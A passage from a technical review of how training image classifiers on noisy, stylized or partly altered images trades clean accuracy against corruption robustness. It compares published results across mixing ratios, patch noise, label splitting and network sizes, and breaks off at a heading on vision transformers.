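Training with Gaussian noise lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 5.02 points with ordinary labels and by 5.17 with softened ones. On CIFAR-10, softened labels recovered 0.18 of the 2.26 points lost, and on TinyImageNet they made the drop larger. Confining the noise to a patch removed most of the drop without changing the labels, and still raised corruption accuracy by 8 to 10 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

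Part of the explanation may be that softening barely changed the labels for Gaussian noise. For noise, $p_{\min}$ is 0.3, and the strength $\phi$ is the product of the noise's standard deviation, a random factor of at most 1, and the share of the image the noise covers. If the stated 0.1 for Gaussian noise is a standard deviation, $\phi$ is at most 0.1, and the labels lose at most 0.7% of their confidence. Patch noise has a standard deviation of 1, and its labels can lose up to about a quarter of their confidence. Patch noise also showed the only clear gain from softening, half a point on CIFAR-10.

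A second explanation is that softened labels suit images that no longer show their class, such as a crop that misses the object. Moderate noise mainly hides fine detail, and a softer label doesn't restore that detail or make the network use it on clean photographs.

With random crops, softened labels raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 points on all three datasets but lowered corruption accuracy by 1.5 to 2.6 points. Siedel and colleagues suggest that softening labels too much for strongly altered images keeps the network from learning to ignore the alterations.

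The gains disappeared when training combined many kinds of alteration. TrivialAugment applies one operation to each image, drawn at random from fourteen, at a random strength. Softening the labels helped when the network trained on individual operations from the set, but the benefit shrank and then became a loss as more were added. For the full set, the best softening rule changed clean accuracy by +0.16 points on CIFAR-10, +0.17 on CIFAR-100 and −0.36 on TinyImageNet, all within the variation between runs. Fixed label smoothing did no better. Varied images already discourage overconfidence, so softening the labels adds less.

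Combining several softened alterations can make labels too soft, because the confidences multiply. Three alterations that each reduce the label's confidence to 0.8 together reduce it to 0.51. Siedel and colleagues combined TrivialAugment with crops, erased rectangles and patch noise. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 0.51 points below that of TrivialAugment alone when they did not soften the labels for the last three alterations, and 1.12 points below when they did.

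### Selecting stable filters inside the network

A consistency loss compares a network's predictions, but consistency can also be measured in its first layers. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compare the outputs of the network's early filters on clean images and corrupted copies during the first five epochs of training. They keep the filters whose outputs change least and replace the rest with flipped, transposed or channel-shuffled copies of those filters. The network then trains as usual and needs no extra computation at test time.

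On ImageNet, the method lowered corruption error but usually reduced clean accuracy in ResNets. The last column shows the mean corruption error (mCE) averaged over four corrupted versions of ImageNet.

| ResNet-50 training | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy with filter selection (%) | Average mCE, without and with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7 | 74.5 | 78.1 / 75.3 |
| AugMix | 76.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 / 71.9 |
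| Label smoothing | 76.6 | 75.0 | 76.5 / 74.8 |

Filter selection lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points in each case. This fits the lost-detail explanation, and Yang, Shi and colleagues likewise suggest that stabilizing filters may suppress features that help on clean images. They describe the trade-off as consistent, but it depends on the architecture. Clean accuracy rose by 2.0 points in VGG19, an older convolutional network, and by 1.8 points in a small transformer trained on 100 ImageNet classes. An ensemble version brought the ResNet-50's clean accuracy back up to 75.6% with ordinary training and 76.2% with AugMix. The published comparison doesn't report the ensemble's accuracy on corrupted images, so it may not keep the gain there.

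Without filter selection, AugMix raised the ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 0.5 points. Hendrycks and colleagues found a gain of 1.5 points, and Vaish and colleagues found a loss of 0.9. Label smoothing alone raised it by 0.9 points. A recipe that combines corruption-style augmentation with softened labels therefore needs a baseline that also uses softened labels. Otherwise, the gain from softening the labels will hide up to one point of clean-accuracy cost.

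## How should clean and altered images be mixed in training?

Training with auxiliary layers, consistency losses or softened labels still requires choosing how many images to alter, how strongly, and at what point in training. Changing these settings usually adds little or no computation and can have as large an effect as the remedies themselves. Yin and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost about two points of clean accuracy on ImageNet when every training image had Gaussian noise added. Another ResNet-50 lost only 0.2 points when half of each batch stayed clean and training started from weights pretrained on clean images.

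### Ratio and strength in one loss

The training loss is a weighted sum of a clean term and an altered term:

$$L = (1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f(x), y)\bigr] + \rho\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f(A_s(x)), y)\bigr]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training images, $f$ the network, $\ell$ the cross-entropy loss, $A_s$ an alteration of strength $s$, and $\rho$ the mixing ratio. One can alter each image with probability $\rho$, or compute both terms for every image and weight them. Both methods give the same average loss, apart from the effect on batch statistics, but the second needs two passes per image.

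The one-feature regression example used for consistency training, where the ideal coefficient $\theta$ is 1, shows how $\rho$ and $s$ act together. If the added noise has variance $s^2$, the squared-error loss is

$$L(\theta) = (1-\theta)^2 + \rho s^2 \theta^2, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \quad \theta = \frac{1}{1+\rho s^2}$$

With noise of strength $s = 1$, the ratio has these effects:

| Mixing ratio | Coefficient | Error on clean inputs | Error on noisy inputs |
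|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Raising the ratio from zero to one half lowers the noisy error by 0.44 and raises the clean error by 0.11. Raising it from one half to one lowers the noisy error by only another 0.06 and raises the clean error by another 0.14, so the last clean examples are the most valuable to keep.

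In this model, only the product $\rho s^2$ matters, so noise of half the strength on four times as many examples gives the same coefficient. A deep network, however, can treat visibly noisy pictures differently from clean ones, so its two loss terms may compete less than in this model. The model is a reasonable guide to diminishing returns, but the ImageNet results below show that it is a poor guide to the size of the drop in clean accuracy.

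### Altering a share of the images

Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, varied the share of noisy images and the strength of the noise separately. They trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, using nine shares from 0% to 100% and Gaussian noise with $\sigma$ of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and repeated every setting ten times.

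On clean test images, the weakest noise left accuracy roughly stable at every ratio, but the two stronger settings lowered it more as the ratio rose. On test images with the same noise as in training, a ratio of 5% greatly improved accuracy, which leveled off at around 10%, or 4,500 noisy images. Accuracy on these matching test images was lowest for the strongest noise.

The study plots its Gaussian results but gives approximate figures for two other alterations. When salt-and-pepper noise turned a fifth of the pixels black or white, clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 91% as the share of altered training images rose. Accuracy on test images with the same noise rose from about 25% to about 91% once 10% to 20% of the training images were noisy. A mild blur left clean accuracy near 92%, but the two stronger blurs lowered it by around 20% when the share of blurred images was high. This fits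 the idea that the network loses accuracy when it stops learning from fine detail.

These results support a ratio near 10% only when the type of damage is known in advance. Each network was tested on the same kind of noise it was trained on, so the experiment doesn't show whether 10% is enough for unfamiliar corruptions. The networks also trained for only 100 epochs at a fixed learning rate. The clean network reached 92.89% on that schedule and 94.22% after 200 epochs, so the loss of clean accuracy might be larger when measured against a better-trained baseline.

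Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested ImageNet classifiers on unfamiliar corruptions. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on clean images, added noise to half of each batch, and continued training at a learning rate of 0.001 until accuracy stopped improving, which took 30 to 90 epochs. Of the nine noise strengths they tried, $\sigma = 0.5$ gave the best accuracy on ImageNet-C.

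They also trained on learned noise, which a small second network generates to confuse the classifier as much as possible. Because this network keeps changing during training, 30% of each batch carried its current noise and 20% carried noise from its earlier states, to stop the classifier from forgetting the earlier noise.

| Contents of each batch | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy without the noise corruptions (%) |
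|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| 50% clean, 50% noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| 50% clean, 50% noise of five strengths | 76.1 | 49.2 | 45.2 |
| 50% clean, 50% learned noise | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| 25% clean, 30% stylized, 45% learned noise | 74.9 | 52.2 | 49.2 |

The last column matters most because it excludes noise, which the networks had trained on. Training with noise of strength 0.5 raised accuracy on the remaining corruptions by 4.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points, or 100 of the 50,000 test images, which is about the size of the sampling error. A mixture of five strengths from 0.08 to 0.38 lost no clean accuracy but gained less on the remaining corruptions. Cutting the clean share to 25% and adding stylized images to the batch lowered clean accuracy by another 1.1 points. The table doesn't show how much of that drop came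 from each change.

Keeping clean images in training also seems to limit the loss of accuracy on low-frequency corruptions. Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network lost 18 points of accuracy on fog on CIFAR-10. Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50, which kept clean images in training, went from 46% to 44% on fog and stayed at 39% on contrast changes, though on a different dataset.

Rusak and colleagues lost about a tenth of the 1.98 points of clean accuracy that Yin and colleagues lost with the same network. The regression model predicts the opposite order, because the average value of $\rho s^2$ was 0.125 for Rusak and colleagues and about 0.05 for Yin and colleagues, who drew $\sigma$ between 0 and 0.4 for every image. Rusak and colleagues' smaller loss could come from using clean images for half of each batch, from strong noise being easy to tell apart from clean images, or from starting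 with pretrained weights. They also trained from random weights for 120 epochs and got worse results, which suggests that pretraining contributed. But their clean baseline had no extra epochs, so some of the recovered accuracy may come from longer training alone.

### Altering part of each image

Clean and altered content can also be mixed within a single picture. AugMix blends the altered picture with the original, while Patch Gaussian adds noise only inside one randomly placed square. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, designed the method as a midpoint between ordinary Gaussian noise and Cutout. It becomes ordinary Gaussian noise as the square grows to cover the picture. As the noise gets stronger, the square loses all its content and the method approaches Cutout, which tends to improve clean accuracy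 but not robustness.

They varied the side length $W$ of the square and the ceiling on $\sigma$. Raising the ceiling improved robustness both with whole-image noise and with noise in a patch, but it lowered clean accuracy in the first case and improved it in the second. The best settings generally combined a ceiling of 1.0 with squares about 25 pixels wide on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, and up to 250 pixels wide on ImageNet, whose training crops are 224 pixels wide.

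The square's centre always lies within the image, but its edges can fall outside. If the image has side length $D$, the expected share of noisy pixels is

$$\left(\frac{W}{D} - \frac{W^2}{4D^2}\right)^2$$

This gives about 40% for the CIFAR-10 setting. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where $W$ varies evenly up to 250, the average is about 26%. For ResNet-200, the chosen square was 350 pixels wide, which covers about 91% of the pixels.

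Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then mCE. For CIFAR-10, mCE is measured relative to the errors of the network trained with flips and crops, which therefore scores 100.

| Network | Flips and crops | Noise on the whole image | Noise in a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.2 / 100 | 94.1 / 88.7 | 96.6 / 79.7 |
| Shake-Shake, CIFAR-10 | 96.8 / 100 | 94.6 / 97.7 | 97.2 / 71.3 |
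| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.4 / 75.3 | 75.6 / 73.9 | 76.0 / 71.4 |
| ResNet-200, ImageNet | 78.6 / 67.5 | 78.7 / 65.8 | 78.7 / 60.4 |

On CIFAR-10, limiting the noise to patches turned a clean-accuracy loss of about two points into a gain of 0.4. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 still lost 0.4 points. That figure depends partly on how Lopes and colleagues selected their models. They set a minimum clean accuracy, 76.0% for ResNet-50, and picked the model most robust to Gaussian noise among those that met it. The selected model scored exactly 76.0%, so a stricter minimum would have given a smaller loss and probably less robustness. When no setting met the minimum, as with whole-image noise on ResNet-50, they reported the one with the highest clean accuracy. They checked the minimum on the clean test images, which makes the accuracies slightly optimistic.

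Patches preserve clean accuracy partly because the rest of the picture keeps its fine detail. When Lopes and colleagues tested networks on images that contained only high frequencies, the patch-trained networks did about as well as those trained with flips and crops or Cutout, but the network trained with whole-image noise did much worse. They used stronger settings for this test than those in the table, to make the differences visible.

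Five published runs of the same network, ResNet-50 on ImageNet, differ mainly in how they spread the noise:

| Source | Noisy part of the training data | Noise strength $\sigma$ | Clean-accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Every image | 0 to 0.4 | 1.98 |
| Lopes and colleagues | Every image | 0 to 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Lopes and colleagues | About a quarter of the pixels | 0 to 1.0 | 0.4 |
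| Rusak and colleagues | Half of the images | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Rusak and colleagues | Half of the images | Five values, 0.08 to 0.38 | 0.0 |

Very weak noise on every image lowered clean accuracy more than strong noise on half the images or a quarter of the pixels. These results come from three papers, two of which share several authors, and only Rusak and colleagues started from pretrained weights. Still, the pattern suggests reducing the share of images or pixels that get noise before reducing the noise strength.

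Patches also combine well with other augmentation. For a ResNet-50 trained with AutoAugment for 180 epochs, adding patches of 150 pixels with noise of up to 0.5 raised clean accuracy from 77.0% to 77.3% and lowered mCE from 67.4 to 65.6.

### Mixing stylized and ordinary images

Stylization removes texture from the whole picture, so the ratio matters even more than for noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in four ways:

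| Training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean-accuracy cost | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13 | | 76.7 |
| Stylized | 60.18 | 15.95 | 77.3 |
| Ordinary and stylized, in equal numbers | 74.59 | 1.54 | 69.3 |
| Ordinary and stylized, then ordinary only | 76.72 | −0.59 | 73.8 |

Training on stylized images alone was worse than the equal mixture on both measures. The network trained only on stylized images handled noise and contrast changes better than the one trained on ordinary images, but it did much worse on brightness changes, with a corruption error of 79.0 compared with 56.6. Brightened photographs still look much like ordinary ones, so the network's poor clean accuracy carries over to them.

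Geirhos and colleagues gave each stylized picture the label of the original object, which penalizes the network for relying on texture. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, changed the labels instead. They restyled each picture with the texture of another training image and split the label between the two:

$$\tilde y = \gamma\, y_{\text{shape}} + (1-\gamma)\, y_{\text{texture}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.8$$

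Debiased training gives an image of a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon a label of 0.8 chimpanzee and 0.2 lemon, so the network still gains from recognizing texture. Each training step uses ordinary and restyled images, with auxiliary normalization layers for the restyled ones. In Kalischek and colleagues' ten runs, this method did slightly better than plain training.

| Clean accuracy on ImageNet (%) | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
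|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 76.4 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| Ordinary images, twice as many epochs | 76.4 | 78.0 | 79.1 |
| Restyled images added, shape labels only | 76.2 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| Restyled images added, split labels | 76.9 | 78.9 | 79.8 |

Splitting the labels raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.2 points over shape labels with the same kind of images, and by 0.5 to 0.9 points over ordinary training of equal length. It also lowered the ResNet-50's mCE from 75.0 to 67.5. Any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.9 beat ordinary training on ResNet-50. With shape labels only, accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points, compared with 1.54 for Geirhos and colleagues' equal mixture. The auxiliary layers and the style strength, which Li and colleagues set to half of the maximum, may each explain part of that difference.

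*StyleAugment* (Chun and Park, 2021) also takes styles from other pictures in the batch but keeps the original label, much like the StyleAug that Umakantha and colleagues tested on transformers. Each step trains on the original batch plus an equally large stylized copy. On ImageNet-9, which has 54,600 training and 2,100 test images in nine broad classes, a ResNet-18 scored 90.8% on clean images with plain training, 88.4% with paintings as styles, and 93.8% with StyleAugment. StyleAugment also raised accuracy on corrupted images from 54.2% to 65.3%.

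The 3.0-point gain amounts to 63 test images, too many for sampling alone to explain. But StyleAugment processes twice as many images per step, and changing the optimizer added another 2.1 points, so the training recipe matters nearly as much as the augmentation. Chun and Park found that also splitting the labels improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness. The clean-accuracy result agrees with Li and colleagues, and the loss of robustness suggests that splitting the labels trades one for the other instead of removing the trade-off.

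Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, also trained on a third kind of image, generated by a diffusion model. They kept the number of images per epoch fixed and replaced some of the originals with these synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, with 70% of the images synthetic, clean accuracy peaked when they stylized 40% of the synthetic images, and corruption accuracy peaked when they stylized 50%. If the originals stay unstylized, a batch of 100 images at the clean-accuracy peak holds 30 originals, 42 plain synthetic images and 28 stylized synthetic ones.

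Stylizing synthetic images worked better than stylizing original ones. According to the study, this is because generated textures contain flaws, so replacing them loses little useful information. The stylized images were further from real photographs on the standard measure of image quality, but training on them still helped. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues similarly found that several augmentations with low affinity improved clean accuracy. The stylization experiments cover only small images, and nobody appears to have tested the same proportions on full ImageNet.

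### Ordering clean and altered images in time

Finishing on clean images reliably raises clean accuracy but undoes some of the robustness. Geirhos and colleagues trained on the mixture for 45 epochs, each covering an ordinary and a stylized version of every image, and then on ordinary images for 60 epochs at a lower learning rate. The second stage raised clean accuracy by 2.13 points, but it also raised the mCE from 69.3 to 73.8, losing 4.5 of the 7.4 points gained by training on the mixture. The final network still beat plain training on both measures, though it had trained for much longer. A shorter clean stage or a lower learning rate might keep more of the robustness, but they tested only one setting.

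Training on clean images first protects clean accuracy only if some clean images remain in the later batches. The stylized-only network in the table above started from weights trained on ordinary ImageNet and still lost 16 points. Rusak and colleagues started the same way but kept half of every batch clean, and their network lost almost nothing. Their noise destroys less information than stylization does, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the share of clean images, but they show that a network can quickly lose what it learned from clean images.

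Retraining only the last layer at the end takes less compute. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed this in 2022 for classifiers that rely on accidental cues, such as the background behind an animal. Their method freezes the other layers and retrains the last one, which combines features into class scores, on a small set of images in which the accidental cue no longer predicts the class. In a ResNet-50, the last layer has about 2 million of the 25.6 million parameters.

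Refitting the last layer on clean images after training on the mixture could reduce the loss of clean accuracy and help identify its cause. If accuracy recovered, the network would still have been extracting the useful detail but giving it too little weight, whereas if accuracy stayed low, the earlier layers would have stopped extracting that detail and only further training of those layers could bring it back. Xie and Yuille's experiment with normalization layers recovered almost two thirds of the gap after adversarial training, which suggests that refitting would recover part of the loss, though noise and stylization may behave differently.

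*NoisyRollout* (2025) uses a similar schedule to train vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text. It applies reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to a mix of the model's answers from clean and moderately distorted images, and it reduces the distortion as training proceeds. The distorted images mainly serve to make the model try more varied answers. The method therefore supports the idea of fading out the alteration, but it isn't evidence about how much clean accuracy an image classifier loses.

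### Choosing the settings

When the degradations are varied and not known in advance, the best-supported starting point is to fine-tune a network trained on clean images, using a low learning rate and altering half of each batch. For one known degradation, altering 10% of the images may be enough, at least when the images are small. If more than half of the training data must be altered, confining the alteration to patches or splitting the labels is a reasonable first remedy. The strength of the alteration should be tuned after the ratio, since strong noise on half of the images has reduced clean accuracy less than weak noise on all of them.

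One way to compare settings is to choose the most robust model above a minimum clean accuracy, as Lopes and colleagues did, but with validation images that are not in the final test. The clean baseline should get as many additional epochs as the networks trained on altered images. Otherwise, the measured drop in clean accuracy will look too small.

The right minimum depends on how many degraded images the deployed classifier will receive. If a share $q$ of them is degraded, its average accuracy is

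$$(1-q)\,\text{clean accuracy} + q\,\text{corruption accuracy}$$

In Rusak and colleagues' table, training with learned noise lowers clean accuracy by 0.1 points and raises accuracy on corruptions other than noise by 5.4 points. It therefore improves overall accuracy once more than about 2% of the images being classified are degraded ($0.1/5.5$). Adding stylized images lowers clean accuracy by another 1.1 points and raises accuracy on those corruptions by another 1.5, so it helps only above about 42% ($1.1/2.6$). These thresholds assume that real degradations are as severe as those in ImageNet-C on average. If they are milder, the gain from altered training images will probably be smaller and the thresholds higher.

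## Does the cost shrink with larger models and more data?

Most of the losses described so far come from modest-sized networks, such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, trained on 1.2 million images or fewer. Larger networks usually lose less clean accuracy to the same augmentation, and some gain, though there are clear exceptions. However, an augmentation that raises clean accuracy on a small dataset tends to help less as more real images are added, and can eventually lower it.

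### Why size should help

In the one-feature regression example from the last section, with noise of variance 1 on half of the examples, a single coefficient settled at 0.67, which left an error of 0.11 on clean inputs and 0.56 on noisy ones. If the model could tell noisy inputs from clean ones and had a separate coefficient for each, the best values would be 1 for clean inputs and 0.5 for noisy ones, with errors of 0 and 0.50. Both errors are lower, but the model needs one more parameter and a way to detect noise.

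A large network may have enough spare channels to treat clean and altered images differently, for example by using fur texture on sharp photographs and outlines on noisy ones. If so, auxiliary normalization layers should add less in a large network, which can learn to do this without them. Size should also help little when every training image is altered, because the network then has no clean images to learn from.

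### AdvProp from small networks to large ones

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* comes close to directly testing whether the cost shrinks with larger models, because it applies the same attack, with pixel changes of up to 4/255, to networks of many sizes. Each network was trained on clean and adversarial ImageNet images together, with either one set of normalization layers for both or an auxiliary set for the adversarial images. Some of the EfficientNet figures below are calculated from reported differences, so they are accurate to about 0.1 points.

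| Network | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Cost with one set of layers | Cost with auxiliary layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.7 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3 | 1.4 | −0.8 |

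With one set of layers, the smallest EfficientNet lost 1.1 points of clean accuracy, while the largest gained 0.6. The ResNets lost accuracy at every depth tested, but the 200-layer model lost less than half as much as the 50-layer model.

Auxiliary layers also helped less as networks grew, adding 0.9 points of accuracy in B0 and only 0.1 in B7. When the same trained network classified clean images with its auxiliary layers instead of its main ones, accuracy dropped by 3.4 points in B0 and 1.9 in B7. Xie and colleagues suggest that a strong enough network learns one internal representation that suits both kinds of image.

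B3 and the larger B7 were both far less accurate when trained on adversarial images alone than with ordinary training. When training finished on clean images, B3 ended just below ordinary training and B7 ended 0.3 points above it.

But parameter count can't be the whole explanation. EfficientNet-B0 has 5.3 million parameters, far fewer than any of the ResNets, yet it lost less accuracy than any of them. The EfficientNets also trained with AutoAugment, so even their "clean" training images were varied.

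The best attack strength also depended on network size. B0 did best with changes of 1/255 (77.6%, against 77.1% at 4/255), whereas B7 did best with the strongest attack, reaching 85.3% at 6/255. Some of the small networks' accuracy loss therefore comes from using the same attack strength for every size.

The gain from AutoAugment alone stayed between 0.4 and 0.7 points at every size, so the benefit of augmentation does not always grow with size. It may grow only for alterations that a small network struggles to learn.

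### Stronger alterations for wider networks

Larger models also do best with stronger augmentation when it consists of ordinary image operations. In *RandAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019) trained Wide-ResNets of seven widths on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, changing only the strength of RandAugment's operations and averaging 20 runs per setting. The strength that gave the highest accuracy rose steadily with width. On ImageNet, the best setting they found was also stronger for EfficientNet-B7 than for ResNet-50.

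This supports the idea that larger networks tolerate heavier alteration, but it doesn't mean that they gain more from it. With tuned settings, the narrow Wide-ResNet-28-2 gained 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and the wider 28-10 gained 1.2. On CIFAR-100, the narrow network gained more, 2.9 points against 2.1. RandAugment rotates, shears and recolours images but doesn't add noise, so its best strength is only an indirect guide to how much noise a large network could tolerate.

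### One recipe, three networks

The 2024 experiments of Vaish and colleagues are closer to corruption-style augmentation. The researchers trained a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a compact convolutional transformer on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 has slightly more than twice as many parameters as the ResNet-18. They used several augmentations, including waves, AugMix, TrivialAugment and PRIME, which combines random filters, warps and colour changes.

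| Augmentation | Cost, ResNet-18 | Cost, ResNet-50 | Cost, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 0.7 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| AugMix with JSD | 3.7 | 0.9 | |
| AugMix with JSD, and waves | 3.9 | 0.0 | |
| AugMix and waves, no JSD | 0.8 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| TrivialAugment | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| TrivialAugment and waves | 1.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| PRIME | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| PRIME and waves | 1.7 | 1.1 | −0.2 |

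The drop in clean accuracy was smaller with ResNet-50 than with ResNet-18 in seven of the eight rows, and the average drop fell from 1.85 points to 0.29. But all eight rows share the same two baseline runs, and the ResNet-50 baseline of 75.6% is about half a point lower than in most of the other studies. Against a more typical baseline, the gains of about a point would shrink to about half a point.

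Chance could explain some of the smaller changes in cost. Each change is calculated from the accuracies of four trained networks. Kalischek and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.2 points between runs of a plain ResNet-50. If all four networks vary this much, the change in cost has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The drops of 1.6 points for waves and 2.8 points for AugMix are therefore probably real. The rise of 0.6 points for PRIME could be chance, but it gives no evidence of the expected drop.

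Training time may also confound the AugMix result. Vaish and colleagues list 90 epochs for all their ImageNet ResNets, but in a remark about individual corruptions they say the ResNet-50 trained with AugMix alone had 180. If the 74.7% in their main results comes from that longer run, some of the improvement from 3.7 to 0.9 is due to training time. The remark may refer to a different network, since it describes one that does better than its wave-trained counterpart on most corruptions, whereas the AugMix network in the main results is less robust than its counterpart.

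PRIME lowered clean accuracy by about three points in all three networks and raised ImageNet-C accuracy by 10 to 11 points in each. One possible reason for the drop is that PRIME alters the images used for the ordinary classification loss, leaving few clean ones, and the capacity argument applies only when training includes clean images. Adding waves to the original photographs recovered 1.2 points of clean accuracy in the ResNet-18, 2.4 in the ResNet-50 and 3.0 in the transformer. This fits the explanation, because most of the waves are weak and so bring nearly clean images back into training. But TrivialAugment also alters the images used for the classification loss and barely lowers clean accuracy, so the kind of alteration must matter too.

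### Noise, corruptions and styles at different sizes

The noise and stylization experiments described in earlier sections show no consistent trend with network size. Lopes and colleagues' whole-image noise lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy but not a ResNet-200's, though they tuned the noise separately for each network. In *Auxiliary Training*, corrupted copies lowered accuracy more in the larger networks than in the ResNet-18, but plain accuracy on that dataset is near 95%, which leaves little room for a larger network to benefit. For Li and colleagues' restyled pictures with shape labels, the apparent effect of size depends on whether the baseline trained for the same number of epochs.

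There is reasonable evidence that larger networks lose less clean accuracy when trained with waves or AugMix. For noise, blur and stylization, the evidence doesn't support a confident prediction either way.

### What an augmentation is worth in real images

For data, a useful measure is the number of extra real images that would raise accuracy as much as the augmentation does. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured it on CINIC-10, a dataset with CIFAR-10's ten classes but nearly four times as many training images. They trained ResNet-18s on subsets of different sizes, with and without each augmentation, and fitted a curve of the form $f(x) = ax^{-c} + b$ to accuracy as a function of the number of images $x$. The value of an augmentation is then

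$$v(x) = f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\bigl(f_{\text{aug}}(x)\bigr) - x$$

where $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the curve for training without any augmentation.

Suppose, with invented figures, that plain training reaches 80% accuracy with 50,000 images and 86% with 150,000. If training with an augmentation reaches 86% with 50,000 images, the augmentation is worth $v$ = 100,000 extra images. When $v$ is zero, the augmentation leaves clean accuracy unchanged, and when $v$ is negative, it lowers clean accuracy.

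With 50,000 base images, TrivialAugment combined with flips and crops was worth about 100,000 extra images, the highest peak among the policies that Geiping and colleagues compared, but its value fell quickly as the base grew. Horizontal flips peaked lower but kept some value up to about 350,000 images, according to a curve extrapolated beyond the 193,523 images available. Geiping and colleagues conclude that varied augmentations that distort the data distribution help greatly on small datasets but become a hindrance on large ones.

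That is the opposite of what the capacity argument predicts for larger networks, but both can be true because augmentation partly substitutes for missing data. Once real images supply enough variety, augmentation helps less but still distorts the training images. This would explain why DeepAugment helped Yoo and Yoon's ResNet-18 on tinyImageNet but hurt it on ImageNet.

Geiping and colleagues' measurements of flatness offer a related explanation. On small datasets, strong augmentation led to flat minima that plain training reached only with far more data. As the dataset grew, all strategies converged to similar flatness, so an augmentation that helps by flattening the minimum has less to add.

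Geiping and colleagues' training schedule may exaggerate the decline. Every network received 60,000 batches of 128 images, or 160 epochs on 48,000 images but only 40 on 192,000. Heavily altered images take longer to learn, so this schedule puts strong augmentation at a disadvantage on the largest datasets. When they varied the training budget for TrivialAugment, the curve kept its shape, but the number of images the augmentation was worth changed.

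### Blur, and two versions of clean

Most of the augmentations in that study are geometric or colour changes, but one is a corruption, a strong Gaussian blur. The table gives the effective size of a 48,000-image training set as a multiple of its real size. A value of 0.5 means the augmentation does as much harm as discarding half the images. Values above 4 are extrapolations.

| Augmentation | Tested on CINIC-10 | Tested on CIFAR-10 |
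|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.76 | 1.40 |
| Colour jitter | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| AugMix | 1.14 | 3.31 |
| Flips and crops | 3.79 | 1.94 |
| AugMix, flips and crops | 3.74 | 9.01 |

Training on blurred images reduced accuracy on CINIC-10 test images about as much as removing a quarter of the training set. Training four times longer made the drop worse, equivalent to keeping only 69% of the training set, so a short schedule didn't cause it. AugMix didn't improve accuracy further when flips and crops were already used.

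The networks in the second column also trained on CINIC-10, but their test images came from CIFAR-10, which differs mainly in how its creators processed the pictures. With that small difference, blur helped instead of hurting, and AugMix was worth several times as much. An augmentation can therefore lower accuracy on one set of clean test images and raise it on another that was processed slightly differently, which matters when images from a deployed camera don't exactly match the training photographs. On CIFAR-10-C, the fitted curves imply that no number of additional clean images would match the benefit of blur or AugMix.

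Geiping and colleagues also built a task in which the augmented images can't belong to the data. They picked one CIFAR-10 picture per class and defined each class as all the rotations of that picture. Mirroring or cropping a picture never produces a rotation of it, yet random crops greatly improved accuracy on unseen rotations. The task is small and artificial, but the result agrees with Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' finding that images unlike the test set can still help.

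In the same study, as a ResNet-18 became wider, TrivialAugment was worth more images and kept its value on larger datasets. Comparing networks in units of images can mislead, because each network has its own reference curve. A tiny network barely improves with more data, so a small gain in its accuracy equals the gain from many extra images. This may be why blur looked harmless for a ResNet-8 with 78,000 parameters (1.05) and harmful for the ResNet-18 with 11 million (0.76).

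Cubuk and colleagues found that the best RandAugment strength rose with the amount of CIFAR-10 training data, although accuracy improved more on the smaller subsets, by about 3.0 points against 1.5 on the larger ones. They had expected small datasets to need the strongest augmentation, and suggest that heavy distortion obscures the signal when there are few images. Their subsets stopped at 45,000 images, just below the size at which TrivialAugment's benefit peaked on CINIC-10. The best strength may therefore rise up to some dataset size and then fall, but neither study measured it over the whole range.

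### Vision transformers

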